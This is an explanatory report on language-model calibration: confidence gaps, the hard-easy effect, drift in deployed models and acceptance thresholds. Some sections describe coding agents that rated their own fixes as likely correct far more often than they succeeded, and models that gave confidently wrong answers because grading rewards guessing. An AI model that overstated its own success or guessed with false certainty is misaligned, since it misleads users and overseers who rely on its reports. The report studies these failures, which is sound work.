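| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |

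Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy. The headline figures must use a different weighting, but the gap is 9 points either way.

The verdicts are fairly reliable because the question sets come with answer keys or known probabilities, but the selection of questions is less reliable. Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Dropping hedged replies tends to raise average confidence, but 54 are too few to matter among tens of thousands.

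HaluEval measures a model's confidence in answers supplied to it rather than answers it produced. Each prompt includes an answer described as the model's own, and the model estimates how likely it is to be right. About half of the supplied answers are deliberately false, so accuracy is 52 percent for every model. Average confidence in the supplied answers was 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54 percent for GPT-o3. The gap of +17 therefore reflects how readily models accept false answers presented as their own. Presenting answers this way raised confidence in experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

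The average gap of +9 also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-o3 appears mostly underconfident, with gaps of +2 on HaluEval, about zero on LifeEval, −3 on BoolQ, −15 on both SciQ and the logic puzzles, and −22 on reading comprehension.

Four models got 95 to 97 percent of the 86 logic puzzles right, and the other seven got 29 to 45 percent. In most cases, the gap between confidence and accuracy was positive for the low-scoring models and negative for the high-scoring ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 89 percent confidence and 34 percent accuracy, a gap of +55 points.

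### LifeEval

Logic puzzles and reading tests differ in much more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, their test on age at death, to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the allowed error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

US life tables supply the true probability. If the person has reached age $a$, the model guesses $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, the chance of a hit is

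$$P(\text{hit}) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from $a$ to $i$. This probability replaces the usual outcome of 1 or 0, so luck in individual outcomes can't affect the gap.

At the hardest level, where a guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2 percent confidence, but their true chance of success was 9.6 percent. At the easiest, where a guess had to be within 20 years, they averaged 80.5 percent confidence, and their true chance was 92.0 percent. Poor guesses explain little of these gaps, since the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8 percent of the time over the whole test, and ten of the eleven models reached 53 to 55 percent.

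The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence falls about as fast as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. As a group, the reasoning models had almost no overall gap, with 53.5 percent confidence and 54.2 percent accuracy.

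Some of that success may come from memory. According to a model grader, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used specific life-table values in about 71 percent of their replies. Michael and colleagues still found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones when they kept only replies with no sign of memorized values. But that left just 45 questions for DeepSeek-R1, 35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 for GPT-o3, so the evidence about the best-calibrated models is limited.

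### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists use the term "hard-easy effect" for confidence that is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. A common explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy guide to the chance of being right, so it varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Noise can cause this even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones right. It judges a question's difficulty correctly three times in four. When a question seems easy, the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80. When it seems hard, the chance is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.60. The model reports exactly these figures as its confidence.

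| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those given 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All those given 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Truly hard | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Truly easy | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

If a researcher published the hard half as one benchmark and the easy half as another, the model would look overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, even though it couldn't do better with the information it has. Dawid's guarantee about freely chosen groups doesn't cover this case, because the researcher sorts the questions by difficulty, which the model can't fully detect.

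This explanation doesn't apply to every hard-easy effect. In LifeEval, the prompt states whether the guess must be within 1 year or 20, so a model that gives nearly the same confidence for both is making a real error. It is harder to tell with the logic puzzles, since a puzzle may be more difficult than it looks. Michael and colleagues accept noise as part of the explanation but add that models can also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

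The effect makes gaps from different tasks hard to compare. Gaps of +25 on logic puzzles and −12 on reading comprehension could come entirely from the difference in accuracy, rather than from a special tendency of models to overrate their logic. When a developer replaces a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one, the gap will usually rise even if the model is the same. Comparing two models on the same questions has a similar problem, because the questions are harder for the weaker model. It is safer to compare results at similar levels of accuracy, or to pool easy and hard questions and look at accuracy for each confidence level. Pooling would show that the model in the example is calibrated.

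Chhikara found that large models tuned on human feedback can be worse calibrated on easier questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hard-easy effect, because Chhikara measured ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The models could be underconfident on the easy questions.

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain of a belief. One confidence figure per answer can't separate overestimated performance from excessive certainty. A study by Don Moore, listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* page, measures all three by asking people and models to guess other people's survey answers and then estimate their own and others' scores.

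### Agents that predict their own success

Newer models have shown much larger gaps when they predict whether they will complete a long task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it was correct.

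| Model | Mean estimate | Actual success | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | +38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +34 |

Chance can't explain gaps of this size. With 100 tasks, the margin of error for a success rate is about 9 points either way. Grading errors are also unlikely to explain them. To remove the GPT gap, 38 of the 65 fixes graded as failures would have to be correct.

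The framing changes the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than fixes from another company's model, while Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were still overconfident in every combination. When the prompt told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount on good fixes as on bad ones (0.11 and 0.12), so the reviewer became less confident without becoming better at spotting failures.

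A model's calibration gap can be small even when its confidence barely distinguishes tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. In estimates made partway through the work, Claude's gap was +0.31 after a quarter of the steps, +0.10 after half and −0.10 after three quarters, so it must have passed through zero. But its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to chance, and its confidence dropped on both successful and failed tasks.

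*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents built on GPT-5.1. On all five benchmarks and with all three ways of eliciting confidence, the reliability curve was below the diagonal, and the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Since all the deviations were in the same direction, each signed gap was as large as the ECE.

Both studies used hard tasks. The agents in the SWE-bench Pro experiment failed on about 72 percent of tasks, and average success across the models in the second study was below 30 percent. The results show that the agents were overconfident on tasks they usually fail, but not that they would be overconfident on routine work. A more capable agent would have a smaller gap on these tasks even if it judged its own work no better. Confidence also depends on the type of task. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to one of these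 models, was underconfident on the four-choice questions of ConfidenceBench.

All these models have newer successors. Anthropic's system card for one of them, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes results on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. It declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. A calibration gap can't be calculated from counts of right, wrong and withheld answers, because they don't show how confident the model was.

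### False certainty

A positive average gap can come from slight overconfidence on every answer or severe overconfidence on a few. Suppose model A gives 1,000 answers at 0.85 confidence and gets 800 right. Model B gives 900 answers at 0.80 and gets 720 right, then gives another 100 at 1.00 and gets 50 right. Both have a gap of +0.05. If a company checks only answers with confidence below 0.95, it will check every answer from model A but miss 50 wrong answers from model B.

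Model B has false certainty, meaning high confidence in answers that are often wrong. A model can have this problem even when its average gap is negative. If model B got 810 of its 900 answers at 0.80 confidence right, its average gap would be −0.04, but half of its answers at 1.00 would still be wrong. To find false certainty, an evaluator has to look at the top confidence bins separately and report how many answers each one contains.

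Gemini models were overconfident in two tests. In Dai and Wang's test, about a fifth of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with a stated confidence of 100 were wrong. In the coding experiment, Kaddour and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at near 100 percent, it succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. Its estimates before starting work averaged 99 percent, so they were of little use for telling tasks apart.

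Across all three models and all types of review, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.70 or higher. That is more than three times the 17 percent maximum for a calibrated forecaster. The models succeeded on 28 percent of tasks on average, so a calibrated forecaster could give estimates of at least 0.70 to no more than 40 percent of tasks (0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28). At most 30 percent of those would fail, which is 12 percent of all tasks, or 17 percent of the failures.

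A calibration gap can't identify which answers are wrong, because the 50 right answers and the 50 wrong ones in model B's top bin all have the same confidence. Separating them takes discrimination, and the agents that reviewed finished fixes had very little, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. Agreement between models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those predictions were right.

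### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

One explanation for confident errors is that tests don't reward models for admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with any chance of being right should guess. Developers choose and tune models partly by their scores on such tests, so they favor models that guess.

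A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - L(1-p)$ points from answering. This is better than the zero points for declining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points raise it to 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. It also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table applies a one-point penalty to those results.

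| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A simple safeguard had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Pro, which answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this safeguard because accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent, even though the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

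Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it declines. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. They would have scored higher by never answering, and fewer than 75 or 90 percent of the answers they gave, respectively, were right. The researchers call this strong overconfidence. It could also be a failure to follow the scoring rule, since a model might put its chance of being right at 60 percent and answer anyway. A stated confidence for each answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

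A model can guess without being overconfident. If it guesses a birthday and reports a confidence of 1/365, it is calibrated, even though it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with two extreme cases. A model that always reports zero confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the maximum error if it is always right. Right-or-wrong grading therefore explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model reports 95 percent confidence instead of 40.

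Errors also arise in pretraining, before anyone grades the model. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that a calibrated base model trained on a large set of error-free text will still produce false statements about arbitrary facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model learns to produce plausible text, and a plausible date is easier to learn than the right one. Later training can teach it to decline to answer, and the argument about grading is meant to explain why this only partly works.

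The link between benchmarks and training is the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI accepts in its summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The experiments show that accuracy scores can discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard, but they don't compare models trained under different grading rules. Another possible cause is post-training, which often rewards answers that people prefer. If people prefer confident answers, models may learn to sound certain whatever the benchmarks reward. Benchmarks and human preferences could both contribute, along with training rewards that ignore calibration.

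Kalai and colleagues point out limits to their proposed remedy. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test with a stated confidence threshold differs from ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined leaves out partial answers, hedges and requests for clarification, and it treats harmless errors the same as dangerous ones. A biography with one wrong date would count as an error, just as an entirely invented one would.

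### Readers who trust answers too much

Chatbot users usually see prose without a confidence figure, so they can be overconfident in a well-calibrated model. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions and a model's answer to each, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers took the models' confidence from token probabilities and didn't show it to participants.

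With ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' own confidence, mainly because people trusted the answers too much. Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at this.

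Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a second experiment, participants' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the answer came only with a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants rated answers as less likely to be correct when the phrase was "not sure" and more likely when it was "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This suggests that models could reduce misplaced trust by expressing the uncertainty already present in their token probabilities.

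Better judgments of the model didn't lead to better answers. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can find a better one. Participants who also answered the exam questions themselves agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

The effect may be larger or smaller in current products. The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50 to 63 percent. Participants had no way to know this. If they assumed that the models were about as accurate as usual, they would have overestimated them for the same reason that a model is overconfident on an unexpectedly hard test. This could have inflated the measured overconfidence, but it wouldn't explain why longer explanations increased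 trust. To find out whether users trust a product too much, a developer has to ask them, because the calibration gap in the product's logs describes only the model.

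## What drift is and what it does to the gap

The calibration gap can change between two measurements even when the model stays the same. For example, users may start to ask harder questions, or the grader may become stricter. A developer who sees the gap change has to find out whether the cause is *calibration drift*, a change in how confidence relates to accuracy.

The term comes from research on medical risk models, which estimate each patient's chance of an event such as death. Their gap is the average predicted risk minus the share of patients who had the event. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe several models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Between 2003 and 2012 the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent, and every model overestimated the risk more and more.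 Their AUROC stayed at about 0.75, so they still ranked patients as well as before. (Harshavardhan uses "calibration drift" for something else, a change over the turns of a single conversation.)

Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The figures come from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start (2001) | End (2011) | Change, in points |
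|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% | +2.0 |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% | −1.3 |
| Gap | +1.5 | +4.8 | +3.3 |

The change in a gap is the change in mean confidence minus the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta G = \Delta\bar{p} - \Delta\bar{y}$$

For EuroSCORE, predicted risk corresponds to confidence and deaths correspond to right answers. Predicted risk rose by 2.0 points and the death rate fell by 1.3, so the gap rose by 2.0 − (−1.3) = 3.3 points. About three fifths of that came from higher predictions. Patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raises the predicted risk. Better anesthesia may have made surgeons more willing to operate. A chart of the gap alone would show one rising line, without separating the rise in predicted risk from the fall in deaths.

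In medicine, calibration often worsens before discrimination does. *Validation is not enough* found that AUROC stayed acceptable in several deployed clinical systems long after the predicted risks had drifted. Missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with the drift than changes in the patients were. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* separates level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct, from structural drift, which requires a new model. In ten years of intensive-care records, the links between many risk factors and death changed, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because many of the changes offset each other.

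### What can change

For a language model, five things can move the gap. Each tends to leave a different pattern in confidence and accuracy.

| What changes | Example | Mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | Users ask harder ones | Falls a little | Falls more | Rises |
| The right answers | A tax rate changes after training | Stays level | Falls | Rises |
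| The model version | The provider updates the model | Can go either way | Can go either way | Can go either way |
| The elicitation | A new prompt asks for confidence | Moves | Usually stays level | Moves with confidence |
| The grader | A stricter grader replaces the old one | Stays level | Falls | Rises |

A new tax rate and a stricter grader produce the same pattern in the two figures, but an anchor set can show which one caused it.

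The patterns are only tendencies. Some chat templates insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this date affects answers to questions the model is unsure about. The prompt therefore changes every day without anyone editing it, which can change accuracy as well as confidence.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that a deployed system has more parts that can drift than an ordinary classifier, including the documents it searches, the tools it uses, user feedback and its refusal policy. A change in the documents can alter the model's answers without any update to the model, and a new refusal policy changes which questions it answers.

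Accuracy can also fall without a matching fall in confidence. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) found this in 36 months of data from aging gas sensors, reported in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*. They trained several kinds of classifier on the first 10 months of data and tested them on the other 26. All were well calibrated at first, and all became much less accurate, but confidence fell clearly for only some of them. It fell most for random forests, whose calibration also worsened least. These were small classifiers, and a language model's confidence may respond differently.

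### The gap rises but the model is the same

Suppose a model is slightly underconfident on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones. The share of easy questions it receives then falls from 80 percent to 50 percent.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Hard | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 0.904 | 0.880 | +0.024 |
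| 50% easy, 50% hard | 0.865 | 0.775 | +0.090 |

The gap almost quadruples, although the model's behavior on each question is unchanged. Confidence falls by 3.9 points and accuracy by 10.5, so the gap rises by 6.6 points. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in real models.

The new gap still affects the people who use the product, who now get overconfident answers more often. A developer may want to address it, but rolling back the latest model update would not help.

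The developer can find the cause by grouping the questions by difficulty, which shows that the gaps in the two groups are still −0.02 and +0.20. The developer can also multiply each group's new gap by its old share of the questions and add the results. Here that gives 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.024, the original figure, so the change in the mix of questions explains the whole change in the gap. Tracking accuracy separately would not identify the cause, because accuracy fell by 10.5 points even though the model got no worse at either kind of question.

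As in any calibration test, the groups can't depend on which answers were right. The developer can instead judge difficulty by topic, question length or how often older models got the question right.

Grouping also reveals problems that don't show up in the total gap. If the gap on hard questions grows from +0.20 to +0.30 while their share falls from 20 to 14 percent, the total gap is 0.025, almost the same as before. If a new policy makes the model decline every hard question, the total gap drops to −0.02 even though the model's confidence figures haven't improved.

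### The gap stays level but the answers get worse

Suppose mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.68. The gap stays at 0.02 because both fell by 0.20, even though the model now gives 32 wrong answers per hundred instead of 12.

The confidence figures are still useful in one sense, because a user who sees them knows to trust the model less. But in a product that shows every answer without its confidence, the error rate has nearly tripled, and an alarm that monitors only the gap does not go off.

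Charting accuracy next to the gap reveals drift in which confidence and accuracy fall equally, leaving the gap level. Grouping questions by difficulty doesn't replace this chart, because the same thing can happen within every group. When accuracy falls, though, the groups help explain why. If accuracy within each group is unchanged, the questions have become harder, whereas a drop within the groups means the model, the right answers or the grader has changed.

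### Acceptance thresholds

Many systems act on an answer if the model's confidence in it reaches a threshold, and send the rest to staff to check. Developers set the threshold in two main ways, and drift affects them differently.

One way is to compare costs. Suppose a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews. If confidence is calibrated, accepting an answer with confidence $c$ costs $10(1-c)$ reviews on average, and checking it costs one, so accepting is cheaper above 0.90. If $C_e$ is the cost of an error and $C_r$ the cost of a review, the rule is to accept when

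$$c > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The 0.90 threshold depends on calibration. If drift lowers accuracy at 0.90 confidence to 80 percent, the average loss from accepting such an answer rises from one review to two. Brom and Weigang applied this threshold to the typed decision model Laya, on requests in Portuguese. With the model's original probabilities, the average loss was 0.99 reviews per request, hardly better than having staff check every request. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79.

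The other way is to set a target accuracy for the accepted answers, such as 95 percent. The developer then finds the lowest threshold that meets the target on a labeled sample. The confidence figures don't have to be calibrated for this, as long as answers with higher confidence are right more often.

Choosing the lowest threshold that reaches 95 percent accuracy in the sample is risky, because the threshold may have reached it by luck. Brom and Weigang drew thousands of samples and checked each chosen threshold against the full set of items. In the main tests, whenever the target was hard enough to matter, this simple rule failed in 39 to 53 percent of the samples. A safer method, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and moves down only while a statistical test rules out a true accuracy below the target. In 190 evaluations with an allowed failure rate of 5 percent, Learn then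 Test stayed within the limit every time, while the simple rule exceeded it in 147.

The safer method needs more labels and leaves more work for staff. Even if every accepted answer in the sample is right, the sample must contain about 60 accepted answers to support a promise of 95 percent accuracy, and about 300 to support 99 percent.

It also assumes that future questions resemble the sample. When Brom and Weigang tested a fine-tuned version of Laya on new items from the same collection of requests, its accuracy was 96.5 percent, down from 97.5. That drop was enough to break a guarantee of 99 percent accuracy among accepted answers in 30 percent of the samples, even with Learn then Test.

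### One threshold in 52 locales

Brom and Weigang then changed the language, using short requests to a digital assistant that exist in parallel versions for 52 locales (combinations of language and region). For each request, the typed decision model Jev chose among five descriptions of what the user wanted. They used 1,000 requests in American English to set a threshold meant to guarantee 95 percent accuracy, then tested it on 1,000 other requests in every locale.

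Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, so it was well calibrated by the usual measure. Yet the promise held in only 8 of the 51 other locales. In the remaining 43, it failed in 31 to 100 percent of the repeated samples. Learn then Test did no better than the simple rule, because using the English sample more carefully does not account for other languages.

The reason is a narrow margin. In English, the threshold accepted more than 99 percent of the requests, and 96.2 percent of the accepted answers were right. That is 38 errors per thousand, and the promise allows 50. Brom and Weigang call the difference the slack of the promise:

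$$\text{slack} = 96.2 - 95.0 = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

Since the threshold let nearly everything through, it could do little to offset a loss of accuracy. The promise failed in every locale where Jev lost 1.2 points or more and held in the rest, where it lost at most 1.1. The losses ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points, with the largest in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. With only 1,000 requests per locale, another sample could change the result for several locales, but not for those that lost 5 or 9 points.

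The ECE was low even though the promise was broken, because confidence fell along with accuracy. The signed gap can't be larger than the ECE, so in the locale where accuracy fell by 9.4 points, mean confidence must have fallen by about 5 points or more. Jev's confidence was lower there, but most of its answers still cleared a threshold that was set to accept almost anything.

A higher threshold would be more reliable across languages. If a model is calibrated at every confidence level, the answers it gives at 0.95 or above are right at least 95 percent of the time in any language. In Portuguese, Jev made 53 errors in 1,000 requests, but only 6 among the 819 answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more. Using 0.97 as the threshold would mean more work for staff, who would have to check the other 181 answers.

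Brom and Weigang recommend collecting a labeled sample in each language. They tested this on the released version of Laya, using Learn then Test, and the guarantee held in 35 of the 51 locales. But in the median locale, the system decided only 4.5% of requests on its own. A local sample makes the threshold more reliable, but it can't make a weak model more accurate.

### New domains and typing errors

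Jev's calibration got worse when Brom and Weigang changed the task. Its ECE rose from 0.020 on the Portuguese requests to 0.076 on news headlines, 0.087 on real and fake news in Portuguese, 0.162 on ratings of political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets. On the political claims, Jev was overconfident in the answers it was most confident about, with a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.60.

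These tasks differ in difficulty, number of options and how clearly the text determines the answer, so the results can't show which difference made calibration worse. On the political claims, the model had to guess a fact-checker's rating on a six-level scale from the statement alone. No threshold reached 90 percent accuracy, and every rule sent every claim to a person. A developer who moves a model to a new task can't use the old ECE to predict the new one.

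Ordinary typing errors changed much less but still caused promises to fail. Brom and Weigang added typos to 10 percent of the words, swapped neighboring words and removed capitals, punctuation and accents. In English, Jev's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 94.8 percent, a drop slightly larger than the 1.2-point slack, and the promise of 95 percent failed in 75 percent of the samples. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, but the promise still failed in 20 percent of the samples.

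Fine-tuned Laya lost more accuracy than Jev. A search for the most damaging typo changed Laya's decision on 27.5 percent of 200 Portuguese requests with a single error. Laya had originally made half of all the decisions that the search overturned, with one typo or several, with a confidence of at least 0.9999. In one English example, the typo in "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather question to a request to play music. A high-confidence answer to a clean question can therefore still change when the question is misspelled. Training on misspelled text recovered about half of the lost accuracy in Portuguese without reducing accuracy on clean text.

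### Updates behind a model's name

Users usually have to measure for themselves how an update affects calibration. Hu and colleagues checked the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no measure of calibration in any of them.

The gap can differ greatly between models. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell real portraits from generated ones. Llama 4 Maverick, in the June group, averaged 87.5 percent confidence and 58.3 percent accuracy, a gap of +29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, had a gap of +0.1 points. A company that replaced the first model with the second for this task would see the gap nearly disappear at once.

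A company may not know that the model it uses has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In *product drift*, the provider retires a model or redirects its requests to another one. In *version drift*, the model is nominally the same, but the provider changes how it runs, for example through new safety filters or default settings.

Facchini asked models from several companies to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service. The table gives the extra investment for founders from elite universities, in standard deviations.

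| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large (2512) | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 with identical prompts each time. The overall pattern of nine effects of founders' names and universities changed significantly over the year, although no single effect did under the strictest test. A repeat after five weeks showed no detectable change. This suggests that a date in a model's name doesn't guarantee constant behavior, but the evidence is incomplete because the 2025 audit didn't record which model the provider had actually used to answer.

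The five-week repeats also give reason not to read too much into two measurements. Claude's figure moved more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell by half, but it had varied by almost as much within a single run, so Facchini attributes the fall to instability rather than drift.

Other audits found changes over days or weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day and recorded their judgments and confidence. On several days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later training cutoff, and its answers changed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, when its chat interface changed. Graders can change too. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated snapshot of GPT-4o used as an evaluator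 gave opposite results in May and June.

These audits show that a provider's model can change without the customer doing anything. Camuffo and colleagues advise keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it whenever the provider, version or settings change. None of the audits measured a calibration gap, and questions about investments or presidents have no answer key from which to calculate one.

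Such a set also makes it possible to divide a change in the gap between the model and the questions. *Continual Calibration* (2026) splits changes in a model's scores into model drift and data drift, and the same step works for the gap:

$$\Delta G = \underbrace{G_{\text{new model, old questions}} - G_{\text{old model, old questions}}}_{\text{model drift}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{new model, new questions}} - G_{\text{new model, old questions}}}_{\text{data drift}}$$

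Suppose the gap was 0.024 before an update and is 0.090 on today's questions. If the new model has a gap of 0.050 on the old questions, 0.026 of the rise comes from the model and 0.040 from the questions. The calculation needs the old results but not the old model, which the provider may have withdrawn. It also requires eliciting confidence and grading answers the same way throughout. Even an identical prompt can affect two model versions differently. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a prompt that improved stated confidence reduced accuracy mainly in older models.

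An unchanged gap on the old questions can still hide errors that cancel out. If an update corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others without changing the model's confidence in any of them, average confidence, accuracy and the gap all stay the same. But confidence is now too low for the corrected answers and too high for the spoiled ones. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, looked for this problem by comparing versions of open models saved at different points in training. They selected the questions that one version got right and another got wrong.

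This selection depends on the outcomes, so Wang and colleagues adjust the two versions' confidence figures to account for the fact that exactly one answer in each pair is right. For example, figures of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.27.

For the 8-billion-parameter model Marin, confidence was measured by how much probability the model gave to its answer across different wordings. On all the quiz questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 of a method trained on the later versions. On the questions whose correctness had changed, the figures fell to 0.760 and 0.825. Confidence followed the model's knowledge, but less well than the result for all the questions suggests.

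## Watching the gap over time and acting on an alarm

New labels keep arriving after a model is deployed, so a developer can measure the calibration gap every day. Repeating the same significance test each day increases the chance of at least one false alarm, because a test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty even when nothing is wrong.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

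If each daily test uses only that day's labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ days is $1 - 0.95^n$. This chance is 40 percent after ten tests (a figure Valentin also gives), 79 percent after a month and almost 100 percent after a year.

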